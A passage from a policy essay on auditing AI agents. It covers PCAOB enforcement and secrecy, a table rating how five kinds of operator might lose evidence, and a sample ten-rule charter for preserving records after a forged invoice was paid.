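The PCAOB tightened its data security after the leak, and KPMG moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice. PCAOB (2022) announced a $100,000 fine for KPMG's former head of audit, who had failed to supervise the people involved. It was the largest fine the board had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

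Inspectors have conflicts of interest too. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board, and in January 2026 it chose a chairman who had spent forty years at the accounting firm EY, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). He knows the work, but such a long career there creates what the accountants' code calls a familiarity threat. In June the PCAOB proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside function in their quality-control systems. The proposal would also let firms discard their quality-control documents after five years instead of seven, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body. This retention rule is separate from the seven-year rule for audit papers.

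Secrecy is another weakness. The PCAOB publishes only parts of its inspection reports, and by law it must keep an investigation confidential until it settles or decides the case. According to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the SEC's chief accountant has complained that firms "slow roll" these cases so that the public learns of them years later. A law on AI auditors could let the inspector announce an investigation at the start, although this would hurt firms that turn out to be innocent.

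Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) report in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* that the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units on 10 November 2026, including the Super Intelligence Unit. Despite that unit's name, the board oversees audits of listed companies and brokers, not audits of AI agents.

### Five operators and six ways to lose evidence

The table rates how likely each kind of operator is to lose evidence if none of the rules above applies. The ratings are judgements based on the cases, since nobody has measured these risks.

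| How evidence is lost | Audited company | Hired auditor | Nonprofit evaluator | Public body | Shared log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody records it | High: it designs the log | High: nobody else sees its reviewers at work | Medium: it can interview staff | Medium: it can require a format if the law allows | Medium: other parties can file their own records |
| A schedule deletes it | High: it sets the schedule | Medium: a contract or law may set a minimum | High: the company keeps the records | Medium: it can freeze only what still exists | Medium: hashes survive, but the content may not |
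| Someone alters or destroys it | High: it has the only copy | Medium: the client has copies of some records | High: it leaves with only its report | Medium: low for others' records, high for its own | Low, once witnesses have a signed summary |
| The company withholds it | High: outsiders see what it chooses | Medium: the client controls access | High: the company sets the scope | Low with legal powers, high without | High: the owner still controls the content |
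| The report omits it | High: it decides what to publish | High: the report goes to the client | Medium: it can often disclose that cuts exist | Medium: it can classify the report | Medium: it depends on who writes the report |
| Nobody reads it | Medium: it has the staff but little incentive | Medium: the fee limits the hours | High: it has few people and little time | High: it has few people | High, unless somebody affected keeps watch |

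Every kind of operator has at least one serious weakness, though not always the same one. A shared log can prevent a hired auditor's notes from being rewritten, and an investigator with enforceable access can obtain the content behind the hashes. No operator is good at ensuring that somebody reads the evidence, so that needs a separate rule.

### A charter for the forged invoice

Suppose the manufacturer and a hired operator had signed a charter before the forged invoice arrived, together with the manufacturer's bank, its insurer and a storage firm. It might read:

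1. A reviewer who closes an alert records what she checked. The agent can't pay until she does. Managers put every instruction about handling alerts in writing the same day.
2. The operator sends each alert, note and instruction to the storage firm within a minute. The bank and the insurer act as witnesses to the log.
3. The storage firm holds its own encryption keys and keeps the records for seven years. Unless the law requires earlier deletion, it deletes nothing sooner without the consent of the manufacturer, the operator and the insurer.
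4. Any signatory that suspects a loss above $50,000 can freeze the records, including the agent's log, the spending limit and the operator's budget papers.
5. An arbitration body then appoints an investigator and pays the fee from a deposit that the manufacturer and the operator made when they signed. The investigator has no shares in any signatory, does no other work for them and can't join one for two years.
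6. The investigator reads the storage firm's copies without asking the operator, and can demand other relevant records from any signatory.
7. The report goes to the signatories, the real supplier and any employee it blames. A referee settles disputes over redactions within ten days, and the rest of the report goes out in the meantime.
8. Employees may contact the investigator or the storage firm directly. An employer that dismisses one within a year must justify the dismissal to the arbitration body.
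9. Every three months, an inspector whom the arbitration body chooses reads a random fifty closed alerts from the storage firm's copies and sends five harmless forged invoices through the system.
10. If the operator closes or has a new owner, the storage firm keeps its copies. The operator has already paid for their storage.

The ninth rule might have prevented the loss. If reviewers approve three in ten forged invoices, they would approve at least one of five test invoices in 83% of quarters, which would expose the problem. If the $400,000 had still been paid, the storage firm would have received each of the three notes within a minute of its alert closing, so the operator would have gained nothing by deleting its own copies four months later. An accused purchasing clerk would have received the report without having to ask the manufacturer.

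On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the charter scores 3 for technology if the investigator's staff check the invoice against the orders by hand or with a simple rule. It scores 2 for evidence, because the log has witnesses but no attested hardware. It scores 2 or 3 for control of the auditor, depending on how one counts a deposit from the parties under investigation. Its overall score is therefore 2.

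The budget papers remain the weak point because the operator holds them until somebody orders a freeze. It could send them to the storage firm as it writes them, but they show its costs and profits, which it won't want its client to read. Sealing the copies so that only an investigator can open them would answer that objection. The manufacturer may also hesitate to sign, since a freeze would preserve records of its spending limit too. The insurer could make the manufacturer's signature a condition of the policy.
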